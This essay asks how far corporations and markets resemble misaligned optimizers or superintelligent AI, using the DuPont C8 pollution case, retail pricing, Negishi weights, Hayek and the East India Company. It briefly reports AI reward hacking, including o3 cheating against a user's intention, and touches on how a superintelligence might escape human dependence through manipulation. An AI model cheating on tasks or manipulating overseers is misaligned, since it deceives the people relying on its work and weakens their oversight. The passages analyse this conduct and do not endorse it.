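The most detailed evidence that a company profited from serious harm comes from *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), which draws on thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River.

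By 1984 people at DuPont knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 they had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with it, and two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not alert the public authorities or the people living nearby. Then in 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the area, and tests found C8 in it.

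That May, the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and build an incinerator to reduce emissions, or keep using it without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to continue without the incinerator, and production more than doubled. The company's own lawyers favoured stopping, so a legal duty to shareholders can hardly explain the decision.

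Shapira and Zingales put a value on each part of the choice in 1984 dollars:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using C8 | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people living nearby | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Penalties that DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

The estimate of the harm is deliberately low, since it covers only six diseases and leaves out all environmental damage. Even so, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth of that estimate, and DuPont could have kept its Teflon profits.

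The penalties look small because they came so late. A dollar due in thirty years is worth much less than a dollar today, which a company can invest in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales use the 9.8 percent interest rate that US government bills paid in 1984. At that rate, the $670 million that DuPont paid in 2017 to settle 3,500 lawsuits was worth about $31 million in 1984. The roughly $474 million in payments and commitments from around 2005, including a health study and medical monitoring, was worth about $66 million. Another billion dollars paid in 2023 would have added only about $26 million to the 1984 value.

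A company that cared only about profit would then compare the cost of the incinerator with the penalties multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. If π is that chance, polluting pays as long as

π × $100 million < $18.8 million,

which means as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 19 percent. This leaves out damage to the company's reputation. If DuPont's managers had expected to lose another $100 million in that way, the threshold would have fallen to about 9 percent. Shapira and Zingales think reputation counted for little, since by the time the news came out, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

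Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's chance of getting caught was probably below 19 percent, because its exposure depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case of a farming family whose cattle were dying. DuPont's managers and lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a study of 65,000 people, which led an independent panel to link C8 to disease. If the events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent.

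That calculation is weaker than the rest. It gives the chance that DuPont would be caught in one particular way, but a whistleblower, a curious regulator or a doctor who noticed a cluster of kidney cancers might also have exposed the company. Almost any event looks improbable if one multiplies the probabilities of everything that led to it. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency briefly let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so companies had been withholding a lot of information without getting caught.

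DuPont also worked around obstacles to its use of C8, as an optimizer would. When C8 levels in the surrounding area exceeded the company's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, DuPont raised the guideline to 150. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When its supplier, 3M, stopped making C8, DuPont began making it itself. It had also helped shape the 1976 federal law that presumed chemicals already in use were safe.

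But none of this proves that anyone in the 1984 meeting was trying to maximise profit. Shapira and Zingales found no document that assigns a probability to getting caught, and they say there is no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm others. The memo of the meeting leaves out important findings and records a consensus that C8 was not hazardous at low levels. The executives may have calculated that polluting was profitable, or they may have protected a profitable product and avoided learning more about an awkward problem, but people living near the plant would have been exposed to the same polluted water either way.

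The study also covers only one company. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it had an excellent reputation and seemed an unlikely offender, and they make no claim about how often companies pollute for profit. The case shows that courts, regulators and concern for reputation can all fail at the same time for decades, and that serious pollution can be profitable during that time.

### Money left on the table

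Many companies pass up easy profits that would trouble nobody's conscience, which they presumably would not do if they pursued profit single-mindedly. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) used checkout records from 2006 to 2014 to study how shops set prices. Their main sample covered 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains.

Shoppers in richer areas tend to mind a price rise less, so a chain can usually earn more by charging more there. DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. In a simple model, a store with elasticity η earns most by setting

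price = marginal cost × η / (1 + η).

In a typical chain, a store whose customers are fairly insensitive to price has a price elasticity of about −2.22, so to maximize profit it should charge about 1.82 times its cost. A store with more sensitive customers, at about −2.81, should charge 1.55 times its cost. Prices at the first store should therefore be about 17 percent higher, but the actual gap averaged 0.4 percent. The median chain gives up an estimated $16.1 million in profit a year, equal to 1.6 percent of its revenue.

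Prices depend more on which chain owns a store than on the store's neighbourhood. When 114 stores changed hands in mergers, their prices quickly switched from the old chain's to the new chain's, although their customers stayed much the same.

The estimate of lost profit depends on the model, and uniform pricing might be more profitable than it looks. Customers who learned that a chain charged more in their area might stop trusting it, which would cost the chain money later. Managers may also find it hard to measure how shoppers at each store respond to prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow take the worry about customers seriously but suspect that managerial inertia matters more. People in the industry told them that pricing teams are often unsophisticated and meet resistance from colleagues who would bear the burden of a change and get little of the benefit. This resistance is the kind of agency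 problem Jensen and Meckling described.

The same chains manage prices carefully in other ways. They change thousands of prices every week and plan elaborate sales. Average prices also differ *between* chains roughly as the model predicts, with chains in richer areas charging more. One consultant said that when better computer systems arrived in the 1990s, companies had to choose between improving their sales patterns and varying prices across stores, and they chose to improve sales patterns. This looks like optimization with limited attention, where managers work hard on a few things and leave others alone for years.

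Bloom and Van Reenen found something similar in factories. For *Measuring and explaining management practices across firms and countries* (2007), they surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the US, France, Germany and the UK about everyday practices such as tracking production and rewarding good work. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But there was a long tail of extremely badly managed firms, especially where competition was weak or where a family had handed control to the eldest son. The survey later grew to more than 10,000 organisations in twenty countries (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, 2012).

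Productivity varies widely even among firms that make similar things. Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?*, cite a finding that US plants near the top of their industry produce four times as much per worker as plants near the bottom. Differences in machinery and other inputs account for only half of that gap.

A randomised trial gives better evidence than a survey that bad management causes low profits, since a survey can't rule out that firms in trouble let their standards slip. PEDL (2017), a programme of research on firms in poorer countries, reports that consultants' advice worth about $250,000 per firm raised a typical firm's profits by $325,000 in the first year. These firms could have bought the advice themselves and recovered the cost in about nine months, but had not.

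### How long companies last

Stross and Kuipers both expect corporations to look after their own survival, but many listed companies do not last long. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, counting a company as dead once it stopped reporting sales. Half of a typical group had disappeared after about ten years. A British study described by Cambridge Judge Business School also found that about half of listed companies lasted ten years, and that only 19 of 1,513 survived from 1948 to 2018.

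In the American data, a company's chance of disappearing in a given year was about the same regardless of its age. This counts slightly against the selection argument, because if markets steadily removed weak firms, older firms should be stronger and disappear less often. Perhaps they do start out stronger but lose that advantage as their products become obsolete, so the two effects roughly cancel.

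But a company that disappears hasn't always failed. Daepp and colleagues found that mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8 percent. When a buyer offers shareholders more than the market price, selling the company may be the most profitable thing its directors can do. These figures are stronger evidence against the idea that corporations strive to survive than against the idea that they pursue profit. The money can move to another company after the first is gone, which fits a Marxist account of capital better than Stross's picture of an immortal hive.

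### Which kind of optimizer?

The evidence shows that firms do not make every decision to maximize profit. A strict maximizer, like the hypothetical paperclip machine, would not give up 1.6 percent of what it could gain because its pricing department kept to old habits. Firms optimize more loosely. Managers aim for profits that will satisfy owners and lenders, and they change course when earnings visibly fall. They pay close attention to whatever they measure and whatever earns them a bonus, but they may miss large gains elsewhere for years. How far a firm can fall short of maximum profit depends on its competition and investors.

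This weaker description still covers much of what Chiang and Stross complain about. DuPont's incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, against yearly profits of at least $100 million from the products that depended on C8. A company that doesn't strictly maximize profit can still refuse such an expense if the harm falls on people whose suffering doesn't show up in its accounts. A firm that misses profits isn't necessarily kinder, either. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that uniform pricing raises prices in the poorest areas by about 10 percent relative to those in the richest.

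How loosely firms pursue profit affects which remedies work. If DuPont's managers had calculated carefully and put the chance of getting caught at 6 percent, the incinerator would have been worthwhile only if they expected a penalty of more than $300 million in 1984 dollars if caught. But Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties also give companies more reason to hide what they know. They would rather reward insiders who report pollution and require companies to tell their boards about dangers. Those measures could also work on managers who never did the calculation, because the harm would be harder to ignore. They would have less effect on a company whose directors already know about the harm and still expect to profit from it.

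## What does a market optimise, and for whom?

Individual firms may pass up profits for years, but economists have proved that under certain conditions a market as a whole maximizes a quantity that nobody in it is trying to maximize. That quantity depends on how much money each person has.

### From the welfare theorem to Negishi's weights

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which people want to buy as much of each good as others want to sell. The first welfare theorem holds that such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change can make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem has demanding conditions. No buyer or seller can be big enough to influence prices, everyone has to know what they are buying, and there has to be a market for everything people care about. There can also be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that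 fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from its price.

Efficiency in this sense is a weak requirement. If one man owns all the bread in a famine and would enjoy eating it, the allocation is efficient, because feeding anyone else would leave him worse off. The economists Arrow and Debreu, who in 1954 worked out assumptions under which a competitive equilibrium exists, noted the converse, that any efficient allocation, equal or unequal, can be a competitive equilibrium if people start with the right amounts of wealth.

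The theorem doesn't determine which efficient allocation a market will reach. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) showed that the allocation reached in equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility, given the available resources and technology. A person's utility is a number that goes up as they get more of what they want. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, so the less one more dollar would add to their utility, the greater their weight.

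This follows from how people shop. Someone who spends her income well buys bread until the last dollar she spends on it adds as much to her utility as a dollar spent on anything else. If λ is her marginal utility of income, then

marginal utility of bread = λ × price of bread.

Dividing both sides by λ shows that her marginal utility of bread, weighted by 1/λ, equals the price. Everyone pays the same price, so this weighted marginal utility is the same for everyone, and moving a loaf from one person to another can't raise the weighted sum of utilities.

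Negishi used the idea to prove that an equilibrium exists. For any set of weights, one can find the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum and the prices that go with it. At those prices, the goods allocated to some people will cost more than their income, so their weights have to come down, while people with money left over need larger ones. He proved that some set of weights makes everyone's spending equal their income. Nobody chooses these weights, which depend on what people own and what others will pay for it.

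According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper, the market gives the most weight to the desires of the people who need goods least. But the utility numbers in Negishi's proof only have to rank what each person prefers. If one doubles all of a worker's numbers, his weight halves and he buys the same groceries. The weights favour the rich only if a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which most people believe but the theorem doesn't prove.

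### Bread and computing

Suppose an economy has a worker, an owner and two goods. The worker receives 60 percent of all income and spends 80 percent of it on bread. The owner receives 40 percent and spends 20 percent of it on bread. Both spend the rest on computing.

Their utility is logarithmic, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A person with an income of m dollars gains 1/m from another dollar. Negishi's weights are the inverse of that, so they are proportional to income, and the market maximizes

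0.6 × (0.8 ln b₁ + 0.2 ln c₁) + 0.4 × (0.2 ln b₂ + 0.8 ln c₂),

where b and c are amounts of bread and computing, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the worker and the owner. As *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) explains, Eisenberg and Gale established a more general version around 1960. If doubling a person's goods always doubles their utility, the market maximizes the sum of everyone's log utility, weighted by their budgets.

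Bread's share of spending is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, or 56 percent. Now suppose that the worker's share of income falls to 10 percent while tastes stay the same. Bread's share becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If total income is $100, spending changes as follows:

| | Worker has 60% of income | Worker has 10% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's spending on bread | $48 | $8 |
| Owner's spending on bread | $8 | $18 |
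| All spending on bread | $56 | $26 |
| All spending on computing | $44 | $74 |

Bakeries close and data centres open as the worker's weight in the market's objective falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Firms want profit exactly as much as they did before. The outcomes before and after the change are both Pareto efficient, so the first welfare theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that change when incomes do. A new tax or a wage cut therefore changes what the market maximizes, and the equilibrium moves with it. Bostrom's paperclip machine, by contrast, would resist changes to its goal. Rich people may lobby against the tax, but their lobbying is separate from how prices adjust.

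### Does a market head for its maximum?

Negishi's theorem describes a market's possible equilibria, but a market counts as an optimizer only if it also tends to reach one. In 1874, Léon Walras, the French economist who first studied competitive equilibrium, suggested how it might do so. A good's price rises when people want more of it than there is, and falls when they want less. He called this process *tâtonnement*, or groping.

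In some simple markets, groping is literally optimization. A Fisher market has a fixed stock of goods and buyers with fixed budgets, like the bread-and-computing economy if the amounts of both couldn't change. *New Convex Programs for Fisher's Market Model and its Generalizations* (2016) shows that for one class of these markets, Walras's rule is equivalent to gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill on a surface. In this case, the lowest point of the surface is the equilibrium. AI developers train neural networks with versions of the same method.

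Even with such a surface, prices can overshoot. In *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets*, Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2023) prove that prices settle in a broad class of Fisher markets, including the bread-and-computing example, as long as there is a limit on how sharply buyers switch between goods when prices change. If buyers regard two brands of flour as identical, a one-cent difference sends all of them to the cheaper one, and prices may never settle.

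In a whole economy, where people's incomes depend on prices, there may be no such surface. The economist Herbert Scarf gave an example in 1960 with only three consumers and three goods. Each consumer wants goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and prices circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Goktas and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people trade with one another and prices move roughly as Walras's rule predicts, so the rule has some support as a description of small markets. But Kirman (2016), in *Complexity and Economic Policy*, says that economists have assumed, but never proved, that people left to their own devices will organise themselves into a satisfactory state.

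Real markets also violate the theorem's other conditions. Negishi assumed that production has no increasing returns, meaning that doubling the inputs never more than doubles the output. Software does have increasing returns, because a program that costs $10 million to write costs almost nothing to copy. A company that charged only the cost of making one more copy couldn't recover the $10 million, so it needs some power over prices, which the first welfare theorem also rules out.

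The claim that a market is an optimizer is therefore a theorem in the bread-and-computing economy but a metaphor when applied to the economy of Germany or Brazil. The metaphor can still be useful, since the price of coffee does recover from a frost and one can often predict what a shortage or a tax will do. But neither people who praise markets for efficiency nor those who call them misaligned can conclude from it that the whole economy is maximizing some quantity.

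### Externalities, wealth and manufactured wants

Markets can depart from what people want in three ways that critics often run together.

The first is externalities. Suppose a shirt costs $15 to make and sells for $20, and making it does $10 of damage to a fishery downstream. The factory gains $5 and the fishers lose $10. Both would be better off if the fishers paid the factory $7 not to make the shirt, so the outcome isn't even Pareto efficient. But hundreds of fishers would struggle to agree on who pays. A $10 tax on each shirt would make the factory stop or look for a cleaner dye. DuPont's decision not to build an incinerator was an example of the same problem on a much larger scale. Defenders of markets generally accept the point, and Albert and Hahnel, who argue against markets, call it a commonplace in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*.

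Weighting by wealth is different because it can happen even when every condition of the theorem holds. If the worker in the example stands for nine people and the owner for one, maximising total utility, with each person counted equally, would put 74 percent of spending into bread. When the workers have a tenth of the income, the market puts 26 percent there, because it responds to what people can pay.

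A defender of markets can reply that this is a complaint about the distribution of wealth, and that Arrow and Debreu's result shows we can address it by transferring wealth first and then letting people trade. But the result requires transfers that don't affect behavior, and governments mostly tax wages, profits and sales, which changes how much people work, invest and buy. The transfers also have to overcome political opposition from the people who would pay for them.

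The two problems interact when a government tries to price pollution. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that many climate models use Negishi weights, partly to stop the model from recommending huge transfers between countries. The weights cancel out the greater value of a dollar to a poor person, so a dollar of flood damage counts the same in Malawi as in Switzerland. Lang describes the result as close to "one dollar, one vote". When he reran one of these models with everyone's welfare counted equally, the best single worldwide carbon price for 2025 was about 15 percent higher. When he let prices differ between rich and poor countries, total emissions were 21 percent lower.

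Most of the rise in the single carbon price comes from Africa, which faces the worst damage per tonne and has the fastest-growing population. The price that would suit Africa best is more than twice the one that would suit the United States. Under other assumptions, equal weighting could lower the price, because cutting emissions also costs poor countries money. But any government that corrects an externality has to decide, at least implicitly, how much weight to give different people's losses.

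The third departure occurs when sellers shape what people want, which the welfare theorems take as given. A phone company can raise its sales by making a better phone or by making people ashamed of last year's, and both show up as demand. *This Hostile Artificial Intelligence Is Already Killing Us* accuses Amazon of using its data and computing power to manipulate individual shoppers and workers. Having the data doesn't prove that the manipulation works, and how far sellers can create wants is an empirical question.

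Suspect wants are also hard to identify. Learning a want from other people doesn't make it fake, since people acquire tastes for jazz and olives that way. A better sign of trouble is that someone would pay to be rid of the want, as many smokers do when they buy nicotine patches as well as cigarettes. A tax can correct for an externality, and a transfer can change how much weight the market gives each person's wants, but prices can't show whether a buyer would rather not have a want, because they reflect only the fact that she paid.

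### The case for markets

Profit is more informative than the paperclip comparison suggests. Suppose a baker turns $3 worth of flour, labour and oven time into a loaf that sells for $4. The $3 is roughly what other businesses would have paid for the same inputs, so her profit is a sign that buyers value the bread more than what those businesses would have made instead. If she makes a loss, she is using inputs that buyers would rather see made into something else. Markets still give more weight to the preferences of wealthier people, but most people have some money to spend, and a company that wants it has to offer them something in return.

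Profit also depends on what the law allows. When slavery was legal, businesses profited from it, and after abolition they made profits in other ways. A defender of markets can take this as evidence that a market is easy to redirect, since a legislature can change what is profitable without changing what businesspeople want. A critic will answer that slaveholders fought hard to keep slavery legal.

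The best-known defence of markets, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), does not rely on the welfare theorems. Hayek thought equilibrium theory leaves out the real problem by assuming that one mind has all the relevant facts, when they are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will be free next week. Much of this knowledge is out of date within days, and it can't reach a planning office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location.

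Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it in one place. Hayek imagines that tin becomes scarce, either because a source has dried up or because someone has found a new use for it. People who use tin don't need to know which, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. Makers of substitutes expand, and the effect spreads to goods that contain tin and to the substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* points out that a price both signals scarcity and gives people a reason to respond to it. A memo from a ministry might inform a factory manager of the scarcity without providing a reason to act on it.

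The argument shows that prices are good at getting people to find ways to save tin, but not that the people who give it up need it least, because a rich hobbyist can outbid a clinic. If nobody can gather enough knowledge to plan an economy, it is also hard to see how anyone could know that an unregulated market serves people better than a regulated one when externalities are common. Hayek accepted that governments may have to act where factory smoke harms the neighbours.

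Planned economies have a poor record on the same faults that critics find in markets. Soviet planners set many factories' targets by weight, and in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were therefore making chandeliers as heavy as they could. The planners also diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton, and the sea has since lost most of its water, along with its fishing industry. Shareholders played no part in either case, and the chandelier makers faced little competition because buyers often had no other shop to go to.

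A society can get rid of private profit and still pursue bad proxies. This is a serious problem for anyone who blames profit, but it doesn't show that markets are the best available arrangement. *New Stanford Encyclopedia Entry on Markets* quotes the philosopher Lisa Herzog's advice to compare markets and their alternatives at the same level of abstraction. The ideal market of the welfare theorems will always look better than the actual Soviet Union, and an ideal planner will always look better than DuPont. The economist Samuel Bowles told the Santa Fe Institute that the choice is not "Stalin's central planning or laissez faire". He cites the Nordic countries as economies that adopted policies Hayek opposed and remained free and dynamic.

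Hayek's argument also depends on what technology can do. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens it by turning local know-how into data that a company can copy and by letting a head office process far more of that data. In an early example from the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to bring larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They allow that some knowledge may stay local, such as how to handle rare cases with little data, and that laws or public preferences may keep some decisions with local people.

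If they are right, a corporation may well be the first planner to overcome Hayek's objection. It could know what everyone wants and still have no reason to supply people who can't pay.

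## How far does the comparison with superintelligent AI hold?

A corporation that planned better than a market would be powerful, but planning skill is only one of the properties that would make a misaligned AI dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, checks corporations against a list of such properties instead of arguing about whether they count as superintelligences. The comparison can draw on centuries of experience with corporations, but superintelligent AI is hypothetical, so the list can only cover what such a system could do.

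### Speed

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways of exceeding human intelligence (summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can think in ways that people in practice cannot.

Firms resemble collective superintelligence more than the other kinds. Hiring more people lets a firm finish more work, but it doesn't speed up a task that can't be divided. An insurer with 10,000 clerks can process 10,000 claims in a morning, but it can't settle any single claim faster than a clerk can read it. If a claim needs three signatures, it takes longer than if one clerk could approve it alone.

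The reading group's notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but that takes no extra problem-solving from Target, which worked out its procedures months or years earlier. Bostrom (1998) similarly remarked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

According to the same notes, the components of a digital mind would run about ten million times faster than neurons. Thinking might not speed up by the same factor, since a program may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same result. Even a machine that thought only a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and would have the equivalent of 83 years to think between a committee's monthly meetings. Uber's managers thought no faster than the judges of the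 European Court of Justice, which Stross complained took eight years to rule on the company.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* softens this contrast by counting an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation. By that definition, some firms already act faster than people can follow. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. But the software only placed orders, and the firm's managers still planned at human speed.

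### Quality of thought

In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines a corporation the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably couldn't play much better than that player, so it would lose to the world champion. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Designing an airliner is different because engineers can divide the work into parts, and Boeing's best aircraft is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone.

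Bostrom expects the problems that a collective might fail to solve to have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately. He suggests that some strategic problems and scientific breakthroughs may be like this. Rufus Pollock quotes the passage in *Superintelligence*, his reading notes on Bostrom's book.

A company can still ask everyone for a strategy and choose the best one. Suppose the quality of each person's proposal follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company always recognises the best proposal. The expected quality of its choice then rises as follows:

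| People who make a proposal | Expected quality of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

The first tenfold increase in staff adds 23 points and the last adds 9. Real companies would do worse, because colleagues with similar training make similar mistakes and because managers may not recognise the best idea or may never hear it. *The UFAI among us*, whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", describes corporations as AIs built out of people and says they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly.

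A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* objects that a sufficiently clever organisation of ordinary people might emulate a mind that thinks more deeply, or even faster, than they do. Greater depth is hard to rule out, since a brain can understand general relativity even though no single neuron does, but nobody knows how to organise people that way. Greater speed is less plausible, because a group can't react faster than its members on a task whose steps must be done in order.

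Yudkowsky also compares firms with an ideal he calls efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't predict in which direction its estimates are wrong, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. Yudkowsky thinks a corporation is often strategically dumber than its own chief executive, and that corporations generally aren't efficient in either sense. DellaVigna and Gentzkow, for example, appear to have found more profitable prices for food store chains than the chains charged.

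This matters for safety because people can hope to outmanoeuvre an opponent that makes mistakes they can see. A regulator may spot a loophole before the industry does, or predict that a company will be overconfident about a lawsuit. An AI that was efficient relative to everyone would already have taken into account any good move its opponents noticed.

### Goals, copying and self-improvement

Firms also pursue their goals less consistently than the paperclip machine would. Their employees want different things, and an executive may turn down a profitable plan because she is afraid of going to prison. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky grants that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have acted psychopathically toward outsiders. But even a tobacco company consists entirely of people who might object to being turned into paperclips, and he thinks corporations seldom act together against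 the personal interests of everyone inside them.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can do enormous damage without hurting its own directors. Insiders may also go along with a harm that reaches them slowly. An oil executive's grandchildren will live in a warmer climate, but if she resigned, she would lose her salary and hardly affect the warming.

People probably benefit from firms being such loose optimizers. Kolt quotes a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable AI agents often scored higher on a faulty measure while doing worse at what their designers wanted. If that pattern holds for firms, a company that pursued profit with perfect consistency would be more dangerous than one with the same accounts but lazy managers.

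Copying could make an AI's goals easier to keep consistent as it grows. When a restaurant chain opens its thousandth branch, it has to recruit and train new staff, some of whom will steal. Bostrom contrasts human organisations with a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal and so avoid these coordination problems. This works only if the copies want the same outcome, such as more paperclips in the world. If each copy wanted to own the most paperclips, they would be rivals.

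Firms do improve, as the Bloom and Van Reenen surveys and the trial of management consultants suggest, but slowly. In another passage that Pollock quotes, Bostrom estimates that better organisation raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps no more than a couple of percent a year. At 2 percent a year, capacity would take 35 years to double. Bostrom adds that organisations need constant reform just to avoid getting worse.

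Yudkowsky explains the slowness by pointing out that a corporation can't rewrite the basic algorithms it runs on, because those are in its employees' brains. An AI could in principle rewrite its own, and each improvement might help it find the next. Later improvements may be harder to find, so it's uncertain how far this would go. A company can already get around part of this limit by buying better software, and it could get around more of it by replacing its researchers with AI.

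### Dependence on human staff

A company needs people to carry out its decisions, so others can influence it through them. Yudkowsky imagines a corporation that considers assassinating a rival's chief executive. The shareholders would receive much of the benefit, while the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison. A law that threatens individuals can therefore stop a company from committing a profitable crime. The company also has to deal with governments, trading partners and other companies, whose people are as clever and as fast as its own.

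A corporation's staff can leak documents and refuse orders. DuPont's staff didn't stop its use of C8, but they left a written record that later helped the people who sued. An AI might keep no record that people could interpret, though its developers could require it to keep a far more complete one than any company does.

The paperclip machine would not depend on staff in this way once it could act through machines. Until then it would need people to run power stations and repair equipment, and they could refuse. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that superhuman intelligence could quickly overcome this disadvantage, for instance by manipulating people or designing new biological organisms. Someone who doubts this will expect a misaligned AI to depend on people, as a company does, for longer.

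### Contracts that leave things out

One part of the comparison holds even if firms are nothing like superintelligences, because it concerns the people who write down the goals. Kolt cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who considers the AI alignment problem quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance. In both, someone delegates work to an agent and can't specify in advance everything the agent should do.

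Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract would align the agent's behavior with the objectives of the principal (the person the agent works for) in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one for an employee, who will meet situations that neither side foresaw. AI designers have the same difficulty with the reward function, the formula that scores what the AI does.

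In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield develop this parallel. They consider a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its way, but the designers didn't think of vases, so the robot takes the shortest path and knocks it over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and culture add unwritten terms to her contract. She knows that breaking the customer's property is unacceptable and that a court might make someone pay for it.

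The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a large bonus for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so a flat wage may work better. The same reasoning suggests that AI designers should be careful about pushing a system hard toward only the parts of its job they can score.

Courts and customs are harder to transfer to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to find out how people use this outside structure to fill gaps in contracts, and to build AI that can do the same. Knowing the unwritten terms would not be enough. METR found that o3 cheated and also described its cheating as against the user's intention. People follow such terms partly because they care about others, and partly because someone can fire them or take them to court. An AI that nobody could punish or switch off would need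 a reason to follow them that didn't depend on enforcement.

### Shutting down the East India Company

Courts and creditors close ordinary companies every day. The English East India Company is a harder test because it was far more powerful. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1765, the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal after its army had defeated him. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers.

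The harm in Bengal came before the East India Company was restrained. Warren Hastings, who governed the province for the company, thought that the famine of 1769 and 1770 had killed a third of its people, which would be roughly ten million, though some historians' estimates are much lower. He also reported that the company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because its collectors used force.

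Some members of Parliament were appalled by the company's conduct, but Parliament gained its leverage when the company ran out of money in 1772 and asked the government to rescue it. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Passed the Regulating Act, which named a governor-general and council for Bengal, banned officials from taking gifts, and made the company show ministers its correspondence from India |
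| 1784 | Gave a board of ministers control over the company's political and military affairs |
| 1813 | Ended most of its monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | Ended its monopoly on trade with China and made it give up commerce, while guaranteeing shareholders 10.5 percent a year from Indian revenue |
| 1858 | Transferred its government of India to the Crown, after the rebellion of 1857 |
| 1874 | Dissolved it, under an act passed the year before |

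Parliament took 85 years after the Regulating Act of 1773 to end the East India Company's rule in India, and 101 years to dissolve the company. In the meantime, the company conquered much of India and auctioned opium in Calcutta to merchants who smuggled it into China. It also resisted regulation. Some members of Parliament owned its stock, and in 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have put it under appointed commissioners. The House of Lords rejected the bill under pressure from the king.

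The East India Company's own directors had trouble controlling it. Employees in India fought wars that the directors had told them to avoid. Oversight of this slow system was also slow, because a letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta.

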